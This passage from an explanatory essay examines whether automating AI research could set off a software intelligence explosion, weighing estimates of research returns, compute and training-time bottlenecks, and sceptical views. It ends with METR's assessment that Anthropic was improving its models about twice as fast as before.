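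These estimates draw on a period when laboratories were rapidly buying more chips. Some of the improvement that researchers credit to better software may have come from the extra computing power, or may have been possible only because of it. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, helps a great deal in large training runs but much less in small ones. If extra computing power did contribute in these ways, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips than the historical data suggest.

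Other errors instead lower the estimates of r. Language models use ideas from computer vision, and OpenAI builds on academic research, but counts of effort in one field or company omit this outside work. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has probably grown more slowly than research inside the laboratories. If so, including it would make total effort grow more slowly, and the same improvement in software would imply a higher r. Most estimates also omit gains from further training after the main training run and from better tools for models.

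The λ of 1.40 is suspicious on its own, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. Duplication and coordination should make the gain less than double. Ho and Whitfill accept that the data are too sparse to estimate λ or β separately, and hope that the ratio r = λ/β is more reliable. But r determines only whether progress accelerates. How fast it accelerates depends on λ − β. If r stays at 1.39 and λ is 1, β must be 0.72, and a tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17.

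Jones designed his equation for whole economies, in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. Nobody has tested it on a workforce that grows 50-fold in two years. Ho and Whitfill therefore doubt that more analysis of old data would settle much, so they propose experiments. For example, a laboratory could give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measure how much less those with small budgets discover. It could also test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones.

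*An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a more pessimistic forecast of what such experiments could show in the next year or two. AI will probably still be unable to do some parts of the research, so its contribution will run into diminishing returns. Those diminishing returns could appear even if a later system that can do all of the research would set off an explosion. The objection applies most strongly to experiments that measure how much today's AI speeds up research. An experiment on how much computing human researchers need could still be informative.

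### More copies or better ones?

Reaching a billion researcher-equivalents is different from becoming superhuman. In the calculation above, every improvement goes into running more copies, so each of the billion is no more capable than the first 20 million were. The company could use its progress to train a more capable model instead, but an improvement used for that can't also go into running more copies.

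Chan and colleagues treat gains in inference efficiency, which add copies, separately from gains in training efficiency, which make each copy more capable. They assume that a model trained with twice the effective compute is worth twice as many researchers, which makes E proportional to A in both cases, but they call this assumption potentially questionable.

Over the 17 months of the example, software quality improves about 500-fold. Nobody knows the rate at which a company could trade extra copies for extra effective training compute, but if it were one for one, the company could run 500 times as many copies, or 50 times as many copies of a model trained with ten times the effective compute.

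Most models of an intelligence explosion describe growth in the number of AI copies, because efficiency is easier to measure than intelligence. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and considers it a lower limit on what might happen, since a laboratory could choose to improve ability instead when that helped more. Ho and Whitfill point out that endless copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would probably change very little. They are unsure whether including intelligence in these models would raise or lower r. Greater intelligence might help research far more than extra copies would, but intelligence has also probably grown much more slowly than effective compute.

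Tadepalli builds a model in which progress in both capability and efficiency is necessary. He divides AI research into a very large number of tasks. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI gets done per unit of computing on the tasks it can do, so doing a familiar task better also counts as efficiency.

If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster, but the tasks left to people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same amount of computing has to cover more tasks, with less for each. The slower of the two therefore sets the long-run pace. Each has its own version of r, and both must be above 1 for an explosion.

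For efficiency, he compares software growth of about 2.5-fold a year with research staff growth of about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of their logarithms is 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07, barely over the threshold. For capability, he uses METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to software. He estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. This gives 3.45, well over the threshold.

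These estimates are uncertain, so he ran 200,000 simulations with different inputs.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both kinds of progress are fast enough for an explosion | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither does | 7% |

Tadepalli warns that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges of inputs to cover the published evidence. His model also leaves out any shortage of computing power for training or experiments. He has more confidence in the finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, which was true in 80% of the simulations. No simulation produced an explosion when efficiency progress was in the slowest fifth of its range, but 85% did when it was in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

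A billion copies would add little if they were mostly waiting for people. But Tadepalli's figures suggest that AI may learn to do nearly all the tasks before there is enough computing power to do them all quickly.

Even unlimited computing power might not make AI superhuman at everything. Ord notes that much recent progress comes from training on problems with automatically checkable answers. On problems without such a check, AI might stop improving however efficiently it runs. Automated research could then produce systems that far surpass people in programming and mathematics but remain ordinary in other work, at least for a while.

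### How long does each round of research take?

In the feedback equation, every small improvement reaches the whole AI workforce immediately. In practice, a person or an AI has to develop the improvement, build it into a new system and deploy it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time this takes the generation time. It can be seconds when an AI rewrites the tools around it, months when a laboratory trains a new model, and decades when engineers invent a new way of making chips.

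Ord uses this to explain why real progress can't follow the equation to infinity. If every round takes a month, there are only 12 rounds in a year, and each adds a finite improvement, so the total can be enormous but not infinite. For the total to be infinite, the rounds would have to shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a limited time. Rounds of half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on would all fit into one year. But it isn't enough for the rounds to shrink towards zero, because rounds of a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on would not fit into any number of years.

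The size of the gain in each round hardly affects whether software progress would pass every limit in a finite time. Even the same small gain each round would be enough if the rounds shortened fast enough, but no finite gain per round would be enough if they stayed the same length.

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to shrink almost to zero. The quickest rounds cover only a tiny part of the work, so they would soon run out of useful changes. But growth can keep accelerating and still be finite on every future date. If software improved by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on, it would grow faster than any exponential without ever becoming infinite.

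Under Chan and colleagues' numbers, a fixed generation time of three months would mean that a 50-fold increase takes between 21 and 24 months instead of 15. This assumes that new software reaches the AI researchers only at the end of each cycle, and that the size of the workforce stays the same until then. Progress still accelerates, with the software improving by about 40% in the first cycle and about 170% in the eighth. Shorter cycles would bring the result closer to 15 months, and a laboratory that could improve a model without retraining it from scratch might have much shorter cycles.

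Ord uses r for a different number, 1 + λ − β. Acceleration begins at r = 1 under both definitions, but other values generally don't match.

### How big could the jump be?

The feedback would eventually stop as software approached the best that a given stock of chips allowed. The size of the jump therefore depends on both r and how far today's software is from that limit. Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

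Chan and colleagues' example comes close to the smaller of these jumps. Its second to ninth doublings take just under 13 months, compared with three years at today's pace of software progress.

Davidson and Houlden's least certain input is how far software can improve before it reaches its limit. In the comments on their work, one of them explained that they had asked various people how software might become more efficient than the human brain and by how much, then had reviewers check the answers. He agreed with critics that the true uncertainty was much wider than the range in their simulations, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. It would also include limits closer than they assumed, which would make some explosions smaller.

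Ord adds that the limit needn't be the highest intelligence physically possible. Progress might level off at the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data. Two laboratories using different methods might then reach different limits.

Under these estimates, AI could become superhuman within months of full automation, but that isn't the obvious expectation. If r is 1.39 and research starts at today's pace, AI would gain three years' worth of software progress in a little over a year. Whether that would make it superhuman depends on how far it already exceeded human experts when it took over all the research, and by then it might well be far ahead in some kinds of work. The same progress could happen in a few months only if the new workforce sped up research immediately or r were near the top of the published ranges.

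### Slower feedback through chips

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, describe two kinds of feedback besides AI improving its own software. AI could design better chips, and AI and robots could build more of the factories that make them. Either would raise k in the feedback equation, so the same software would support a larger workforce. Both would probably start more gradually than the software feedback, but they could become very fast and could continue even if the software feedback faded.

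Diminishing returns look much less serious for chips. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, a podcast interview, the researcher Carl Shulman cites data in which computing performance rose a million-fold while the research workforce behind it grew only 18-fold. A million-fold rise is about 20 doublings, and an 18-fold rise is about 4.2:

20 ÷ 4.2 ≈ 4.8 doublings of performance for each doubling of researchers

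If AI did the research, each doubling of chip performance would also roughly double the research workforce, a far larger increase than the next doubling would require. By this measure, chip research is well past the threshold that software research may only just reach.

The difficulty is how long each round of improvement takes. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who ran on the chips they were improving. If the first doubling of chip speed took two years, the researchers would then think twice as fast and need only one year for the second, then six months, then three. All the later doublings would be finished by the end of the fourth year. But thinking twice as fast wouldn't let the researchers build a factory twice as fast. Ord notes that chip progress has also required growing investment, and that a new generation of chips takes a minimum time to produce,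 especially if it needs a new manufacturing method.

A software explosion could therefore be over before the first AI-designed factory opened. If the software feedback faded instead, chips could still accelerate AI progress some years later. Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one company or country, because it needs little beyond chips the company already has. An explosion that also depended on chip production would involve many countries and industries, and outsiders would be more likely to notice new factories than new software inside a laboratory.

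## What could slow or stop the feedback?

The forecasts of 15 or 17 months assume that only the growing difficulty of finding new ideas holds AI researchers back. But these researchers would also need chips for experiments, suitable data and months for training runs, and people might still have to do some of the work. Chan and colleagues find the evidence on all of these obstacles mixed, indirect or missing.

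A shortage of chips for experiments might stop the feedback from sustaining itself, but AI could still become superhuman later, as companies built more data centres. A lack of suitable data might keep AI from ever becoming superhuman in some fields. Slow factories and cautious hospitals wouldn't stop a laboratory from building superhuman AI, but they could delay most of its effects on everyone else.

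### Chips for experiments

Researchers usually test a new training method by training a model with it. If a laboratory gets 1,000 times as many researchers and no new chips, each researcher has a thousandth as much computing power for these tests. They may still get a lot done by planning carefully and running only the most informative experiments. Or they may have plenty of promising ideas but too little computing power to find out which ones work.

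Economists measure the difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If staff become 1% more expensive relative to computing, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ% more computing per employee. When σ is above 1, labour and computing are substitutes, and extra labour can keep making up for a lack of computing. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed amount of computing limits what researchers can achieve, however many there are. At σ = 0, labour and computing are useful only in fixed proportions, like buses and bus drivers.

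In the standard formula, with equal weight on both,

research effort = (½ × computing^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½ × labour^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Computing and labour both start at 1. At σ = 1, the formula becomes the square root of the product of computing and labour. The table keeps computing at 1 and increases only labour.

| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With a million times |
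|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.89 | 2.9 | 16 | 76 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | 320,000 |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It uses 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu took staff numbers from a business database and the price of computing from chip rental costs. They took pay figures from company accounts where they could, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. They had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024.

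The baseline estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing, is 2.58. At that value, a doubling in the price of staff relative to computing goes with about six times as much computing per employee. Labour and computing would then be good substitutes, and a shortage of chips wouldn't prevent an explosion.

For the second estimate, they assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. They estimated the number of such experiments by dividing the computing used for research by the computing used for training, and got σ = −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

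The two estimates come from the same history, in which computing became much cheaper relative to staff but took up a growing share of spending. If something gets cheaper and takes up more of the budget, the buyer is probably using it in place of other things. But leading training runs grew faster than chips got cheaper, so experiments at full scale became more expensive. For example, if computing costs half as much as before and a leading run uses eight times as much of it, a full-scale experiment costs four times as much. If companies devote more of their budgets to something that is getting more expensive, they probably can't replace it with other things.

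Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had somewhat better data for the baseline, but if the baseline were right, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer, and in fact the answer reversed. The second estimate depends heavily on the assumption that research computing was always a third of training computing, because this makes the number of frontier experiments constant throughout the data. If the true ratio changed much, the estimate could be badly wrong.

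They repeated the analysis with different samples and measurements, and describe the results as qualitatively similar. However, when they calculated the price of computing differently, the baseline estimate fell to 0.89. That is below 1, the value at which their model's conclusion changes, but too close to it for the data to show which side the true value is on.

The switch changes what an explosion requires. If σ is above 1, the usual condition applies and r must be above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research effort must be above 1. Ho and Whitfill cut their estimates to a third by making this adjustment. If σ is below 1, the feedback can sustain itself only if new ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, human researchers could set off an explosion on their own, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

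But this condition is only for acceleration that never ends. At σ = 0.89, research effort in the table's example can grow to about 325 times its original level, and a workforce a thousand times larger would bring it to 16 times. A shortage of chips could therefore rule out an explosion in the economists' sense and still allow a large burst of progress first.

The main way around the limit is to learn from smaller experiments. Researchers already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is good enough, a laboratory can run 1,000 of them in place of one full-size experiment. Whitfill and Wu note that such a fixed advantage doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. To change those conditions, the AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests, but some methods, like the transformer, show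 most of their value only at large scale.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, also concluded that workarounds were possible. AI researchers could look for approaches that need less computing, or for improvements that need almost no experiments. For example, a faster version of an existing program can be timed on a few chips. Chan and colleagues nevertheless accept that the limited data rule out a software-driven explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to leading training runs. They think nobody yet knows whether experiments have to grow that much.

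### Tasks that AI can't do

Suppose AI can do 90% of a research project almost instantly, but people have to do the other 10% at their usual speed. The project can go at most ten times as fast, however fast the AI is. If people have to do only 1%, the maximum is 100 times. Economists call the slow tasks weak links, an idea used in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. When machines take over a task, its output becomes cheap and plentiful, and the tasks that machines can't do make up more of the total cost. Growth then depends increasingly on whatever is essential and hard to improve. Farming, for example, became enormously more productive and shrank to a small part of rich economies.

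*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, 2026) fits a model of this kind to American economic history. In the model, automation makes growth accelerate, but slowly. Output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and only 19% higher in 2060. Even when rapidly improving machines do most tasks, the tasks still done by humans limit total output.

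Those figures are for the whole economy, which includes a lot of physical work and personal service. AI research has much less of either. Jones and Tonetti could be right about the economy in 2040 even if work inside a few laboratories had become many times faster.

The tenfold maximum is also the strictest case, because it assumes that the human part can't shrink. A research team can sometimes do more of one thing to make up for less of another, such as running many automated checks in place of one careful human review. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* includes a ceiling that allows for this. It uses a different σ, which measures how well research tasks can replace one another, and assumes that people move to the tasks AI can't do:

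ceiling on research capacity = (1 ÷ human-only share)^(1/(1 − σ))

| Share of tasks that only people can do | Ceiling at σ = 0 | Ceiling at σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 370 times |
| 4% | 25 times | 3,800 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 130,000 times |

These are the most that research could gain from unlimited AI work. The value of 0.61 comes from Epoch AI's GATE model of the economy, and nobody has measured it for the tasks in AI research. If 10% of the work stays human, the ceiling could therefore be 10 or several hundred, depending on the value for those tasks.

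The ceiling also rises as AI learns more tasks. If each doubling of METR's time horizon removes about 60% of the remaining human-only research, as Tadepalli estimates, three doublings would cut a 10% share to 0.64%. Even at σ = 0, that would raise the ceiling from 10 times to about 156 times. At the recent rate of one doubling every 131 days, it would take 13 months. This assumes that a task is hard for AI only if it takes people a long time. Deciding which research question to pursue might take an afternoon and still be among the last things AI learns to do well.

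*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, July 2026) gives the most developed reply to the weak-link argument. It models several fields of research that help one another. For example, better chips allow more AI researchers to work on software, and better software can help to design chips. The model also includes economic feedback, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive when the combined feedback outweighs diminishing returns.

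Two fields can keep accelerating together even if neither could by itself. Suppose, as an invented example, that each improvement in software leads to another that is 80% as large in the next round. An improvement of 10 units is followed by 8, then 6.4, then 5.1, and the effect dies out. Now suppose that each software improvement also leads to a hardware improvement half as large, and that each hardware improvement leads to improvements half as large in both fields. Starting from the same 10 units, the software gains are 8, then 8.9, then 10.4, then 12.1.

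Chan and colleagues conclude from this work that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could, in principle, set off an intelligence explosion even if some tasks are hard to automate. This counters the claim that a few tasks left to humans must always prevent one. It doesn't establish that automation will be fast enough, and there are no good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. The argument also depends on automating hardware research, and an explosion that needed both kinds of research would probably be slower than one that needed only software research.

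### Training runs that take months

AI researchers might find a year's worth of improvements in a week, but then have to wait three months or more for the next model to finish training before they could use most of them.

Forethought examined this delay with a spreadsheet model in a rough research note from March 2025, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. The note compares a software intelligence explosion in which the laboratory must train each new generation of AI from scratch with one in which it doesn't have to.

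| First training run | Effect of retraining | Length of the explosion, except with very extreme inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | about 3 times as long | more than 10 months |
| 30 days | about twice as long | more than 7 months |

A more theoretical calculation in the same note gave shorter delays because it assumed that training runs would already be short when the explosion began. A laboratory that entered full automation with 100-day runs would therefore lose more time than one that already used short ones.

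With the same chips, however, a 10-day run uses only a tenth of the computing of a 100-day run, so training has to become ten times as efficient to produce an equally good model. If efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, as in Chan and colleagues' example, that takes about 15 months. AI researchers might do it much sooner, but any efficiency gain used to shorten the run can't also be used to improve the model. After a fourfold gain, for instance, the laboratory could halve the run to 50 days and still double the model's effective compute.

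A laboratory could also avoid some retraining. Developers already improve finished models with further training and better tools, and Chan and colleagues suggest that a laboratory might do this repeatedly with the same model. It is unclear how much a model could improve this way. If some gains need a new model trained from scratch, the laboratory would have frequent small improvements and occasional large ones.

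Training time is a weak argument against the feedback itself, since progress can keep accelerating even if every round takes some minimum time, but it is a much better reason to doubt the shortest forecasts. If retraining tripled the length of an intelligence explosion that would otherwise take four months, it would take about a year.

### Fields where answers are slow to check

AI learned much of what it knows from text on the internet and from demonstrations by human experts. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the internet will no longer provide new data fast enough to sustain even today's pace of progress. Human experts may also struggle to produce useful demonstrations for a system that is already better than they are.

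In mathematics and programming, developers have found a partial substitute. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks them, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. This works best when checking is quick and reliable. A system can go through 1,440 rounds of trial and correction in a day if each check takes a minute, but only two in a year if each check is a six-month clinical trial. Running 1,000 trials side by side would be very expensive and would give the system more data, but it would still get only two rounds a year.

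AI research seems to be one of the easier fields for checking results quickly. An AI can change a training method, run it and see whether the resulting model scores higher. More practice at tasks with quick checks might not teach an AI much about other tasks, so AI could become superhuman at improving AI long before it is good at medicine, management or politics.

Human experts are a reason to doubt that slow feedback is an absolute barrier. A good biologist becomes an expert through a few decades of reading, advice and experiments, which is very little experience by the standards of AI training. So it must be possible to learn biology from limited data. Automated researchers would look for better learning methods, but they might not find them quickly. Of the limits on AI research itself, slow feedback could do the most to keep AI from becoming superhuman in general, because more chips or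 more copies would not necessarily overcome it.

### Thorstad's case against the singularity

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a broader objection in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). The hypothesis is that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Thorstad argues that its defenders have given too little support for the growth assumptions it rests on.

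He argues that sustained, accelerating growth in intelligence would be extraordinary, so claims that it will happen need strong evidence. He points out that ideas usually get harder to find, that one slow component can hold back a whole system, and that growth uses resources and runs into physical limits. He also argues that large improvements in a system's inputs often produce small improvements in what it can do. Computing power has grown exponentially, but performance in chess, Go and weather forecasting has tended to rise only linearly. So even an explosion in computing or software might produce only steady progress in intelligence.

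Thorstad also examines two well-known philosophical defences of the hypothesis, by David Chalmers and by Bostrom, and concludes that neither meets the burden of proof. Bostrom's equation shows what would follow if AI improved itself faster than the work got harder, but it can't show that this will happen, which is the point in dispute.

Later research has addressed some of these objections. Researchers now estimate the returns to research effort directly, and an r above 1 already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. But the estimates are uncertain, and most leave out the computing that experiments need, which is one of the bottlenecks Thorstad had in mind. His complaint that the evidence is thin still holds, though less strongly than before.

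Whether progress follows a straight line depends on the scale used to measure it. In chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about ten times as much as the opponent, and a player rated 800 points above, about 100 times as much. A program that gains 400 points every few years is therefore improving linearly by its rating but exponentially by its odds of beating a given opponent. Intelligence has no agreed scale, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* acknowledges, so it is hard to say whether progress in it is linear or exponential. It matters more which tasks AI can do better than the best people, and how soon.

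Thorstad's argument is less damaging on that question. AI could outperform the best human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks without being orders of magnitude more intelligent, and chess programs overtook the world champion while improving at a steady rate. His argument is strong against claims of endless runaway growth, but it gives much less reason to rule out a few years of unusually fast progress that end with a very large number of copies of an AI somewhat above human level.

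### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect the effects of AI to unfold over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it with electricity and the internet. They consider AI important, but call it "normal" because they think people and institutions will shape how it spreads, as they did with earlier technologies, and can largely control how fast.

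Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. A better model can appear overnight, but a hospital that wants to use it still has to find out where it fails, change its procedures, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Electricity took decades to raise productivity much, because factories had to be redesigned around it. They expect people to be most cautious where errors can kill. Self-driving cars improved through years of driving on real roads, and their developers couldn't safely have sped this up by deploying millions of untested cars.

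Their second argument is that many real tasks leave little room to improve on human ability. Computers can far outperform people at chess, but many real tasks, they argue, are hard because of chance and missing information, and extra intelligence helps only a little. They doubt, for instance, that AI could forecast elections much better than trained people can. They also distinguish intelligence from power. However capable a system is, what it can do depends on the access and authority that people give it, and people with good tools also become more capable.

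In November 2025, proponents of the view that AI is a normal technology published a joint statement with members of the AI Futures Project, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The two sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until strong AGI existed, and that such an AGI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it in the near future. Much of the dispute is now about whether such systems are likely to arrive soon, and less of it is about whether they would matter if they did.

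Narayanan and Kapoor have continued to stress the difference between ability and reliability. In February 2026, they and several colleagues found in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that recent gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. A system that succeeds nine times out of ten may do well on a test and still be useless to a bank if nobody can tell which answers are wrong. Unreliability is also a problem in AI research, where an unnoticed error in an experiment can waste weeks.

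Slow adoption is a weaker objection to the feedback in AI research than to forecasts of sudden economic growth. An AI laboratory can use its new model the day training ends, its staff know the technology well, and it can undo most mistakes in its software. A hospital's caution about adopting AI is therefore weak evidence of how quickly an AI company will use its own model to build the next one.

The argument that AI has limited room to outperform the best humans is more serious, because such a limit would make superhuman AI less powerful even if it arrived early. But the limit would matter more for some tasks than others. Elections may be close to unpredictable for everyone, but there is no obvious reason why the best human programmers or chip designers should be near the limit of what is possible. And millions of copies of an AI working around the clock could still do a great deal, even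 if the AI was only slightly better than the best expert at each task.

### Fast AI, slow effects

The limits on experiments and on automating the last tasks would mostly postpone superhuman AI. Both are strongest when the stock of chips is fixed, but companies keep adding chips. A laboratory short of computing power for experiments could keep its training runs at the same size for a while and use the new chips for experiments. Even without an explosion, human researchers would keep improving AI, as they have until now. These limits would prevent superhuman AI altogether only if ordinary progress also stalled.

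Physical constraints could limit the effects of superhuman AI at first. Chan and colleagues concede that even generally superhuman systems might not greatly speed up technological progress, because scientific experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and compliance with regulations all take time. For example, an AI might design a better battery in an afternoon, but building the factory to make it could still take years.

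The delay would differ between harmful and helpful uses. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads on its own, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person. A rule that makes a hospital test a new system for two years protects its patients but doesn't slow down someone who ignores the rules.

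## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

If the feedback in premise 3 is real, AI models should be improving faster than they did when people wrote all the laboratories' code. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, gives the most detailed public evidence on this. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was the main reason. Outsiders can check only part of the case for either conclusion.

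### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with a combined effort of about two and a half full-time people. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much AI had contributed, and whether anything would soon get in the way. METR had not expected a large acceleration. Ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on growing compute, so speeding up that much would have required a remarkable increase in something else.

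Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, and data on training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and the efficiency of its training methods. METR also saw internal surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

Unreleased models matter because a laboratory can use a model in its own research long before selling it, or without ever selling it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training the first in July and the last in September or October.

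METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The public version leaves out key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a statement from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Both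 reasons may be sincere, but readers still cannot check much of the case for themselves.

### How METR measured the pace

The main public evidence is a score that Anthropic calculates for each of its models, using its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index of this kind combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. It treats a model's success as depending on the gap between the model's ability and the difficulty of the task:

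chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The number a sets how quickly the chance increases as ability rises above difficulty. A program then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. The formula doesn't fix the units, so Epoch AI chose a scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

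On Anthropic's version, METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), by a LessWrong user who redrew METR's chart, puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives an earlier pace of about 15 points a year.

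The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and METR's other choices affect the estimate more. Suppose three models come out a year apart. The first can solve only the tasks in an easy benchmark, the second can also solve those in a medium one, and the third can also solve those in a hard one. If each benchmark is 10 points harder than the one before, progress was steady. If the hard one is instead 20 points harder than the medium one, progress was twice as fast in the second year. When METR tried other assumptions about how difficulty is distributed, its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well.

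Adding other developers' models to the calculation lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated how good its models were, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

Anthropic made its own estimates before METR finished. Some are in its system cards, the technical documents it publishes with new models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, compares them with METR's.

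| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's August risk report, public version | significantly faster, but less than 2 times |
| The same report, private version | just below 2 times |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | about 1.7 times |
| METR, main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
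| METR, other assumptions about difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 to 3) |

METR's main figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. METR's overall judgement also draws on the evidence that Anthropic removed, and not everyone on the team agreed with that judgement. METR compares the current pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, and applies its judgement only to well-specified tasks.

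That restriction matters a great deal, because benchmarks favour the easily checked tasks that AI is best at. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will manage some software projects that would take a person years, as long as they are easy to check and need few new ideas. METR lists the focus on checkable tasks as a reason it may have overestimated the speed-up, but it also saw signs that the index had sometimes understated how much more useful new models were in practice.

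The ratio would also overstate the acceleration if Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, because part of the increase would be a return to its normal pace. For example, going from 15 points a year to 29 is a 1.9-fold increase, but if 20 points a year would have been normal, the increase over that pace is only about 1.5-fold.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Its best guess, which it describes as very uncertain, is that AI now accounts for about 80% of it. At that share, if the pace has doubled, the company would still be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. If the pace has risen only 1.3-fold, the low end of METR's range, AI has added about a quarter to the old pace.

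One researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. Now that AI writes the code, they try far more experiments. Mostly, people choose the work and AI assists. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs that this might change soon.

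But another researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, when the faster trend began, and that AI's share has grown since. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that, as she understands METR's reasoning, a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but none explains why it has lasted.

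In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic's employees reported that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times as productive in October. This was twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

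Even if the staff are right that AI has made them 12 times as productive, the overall pace could still only have doubled. In a 100-day project, people might spend 55 days working and 45 waiting for experiments and training runs. If AI makes the work 12 times as fast, it takes less than five days, but the waiting still takes 45. The project then takes about 50 days, half as long as before.

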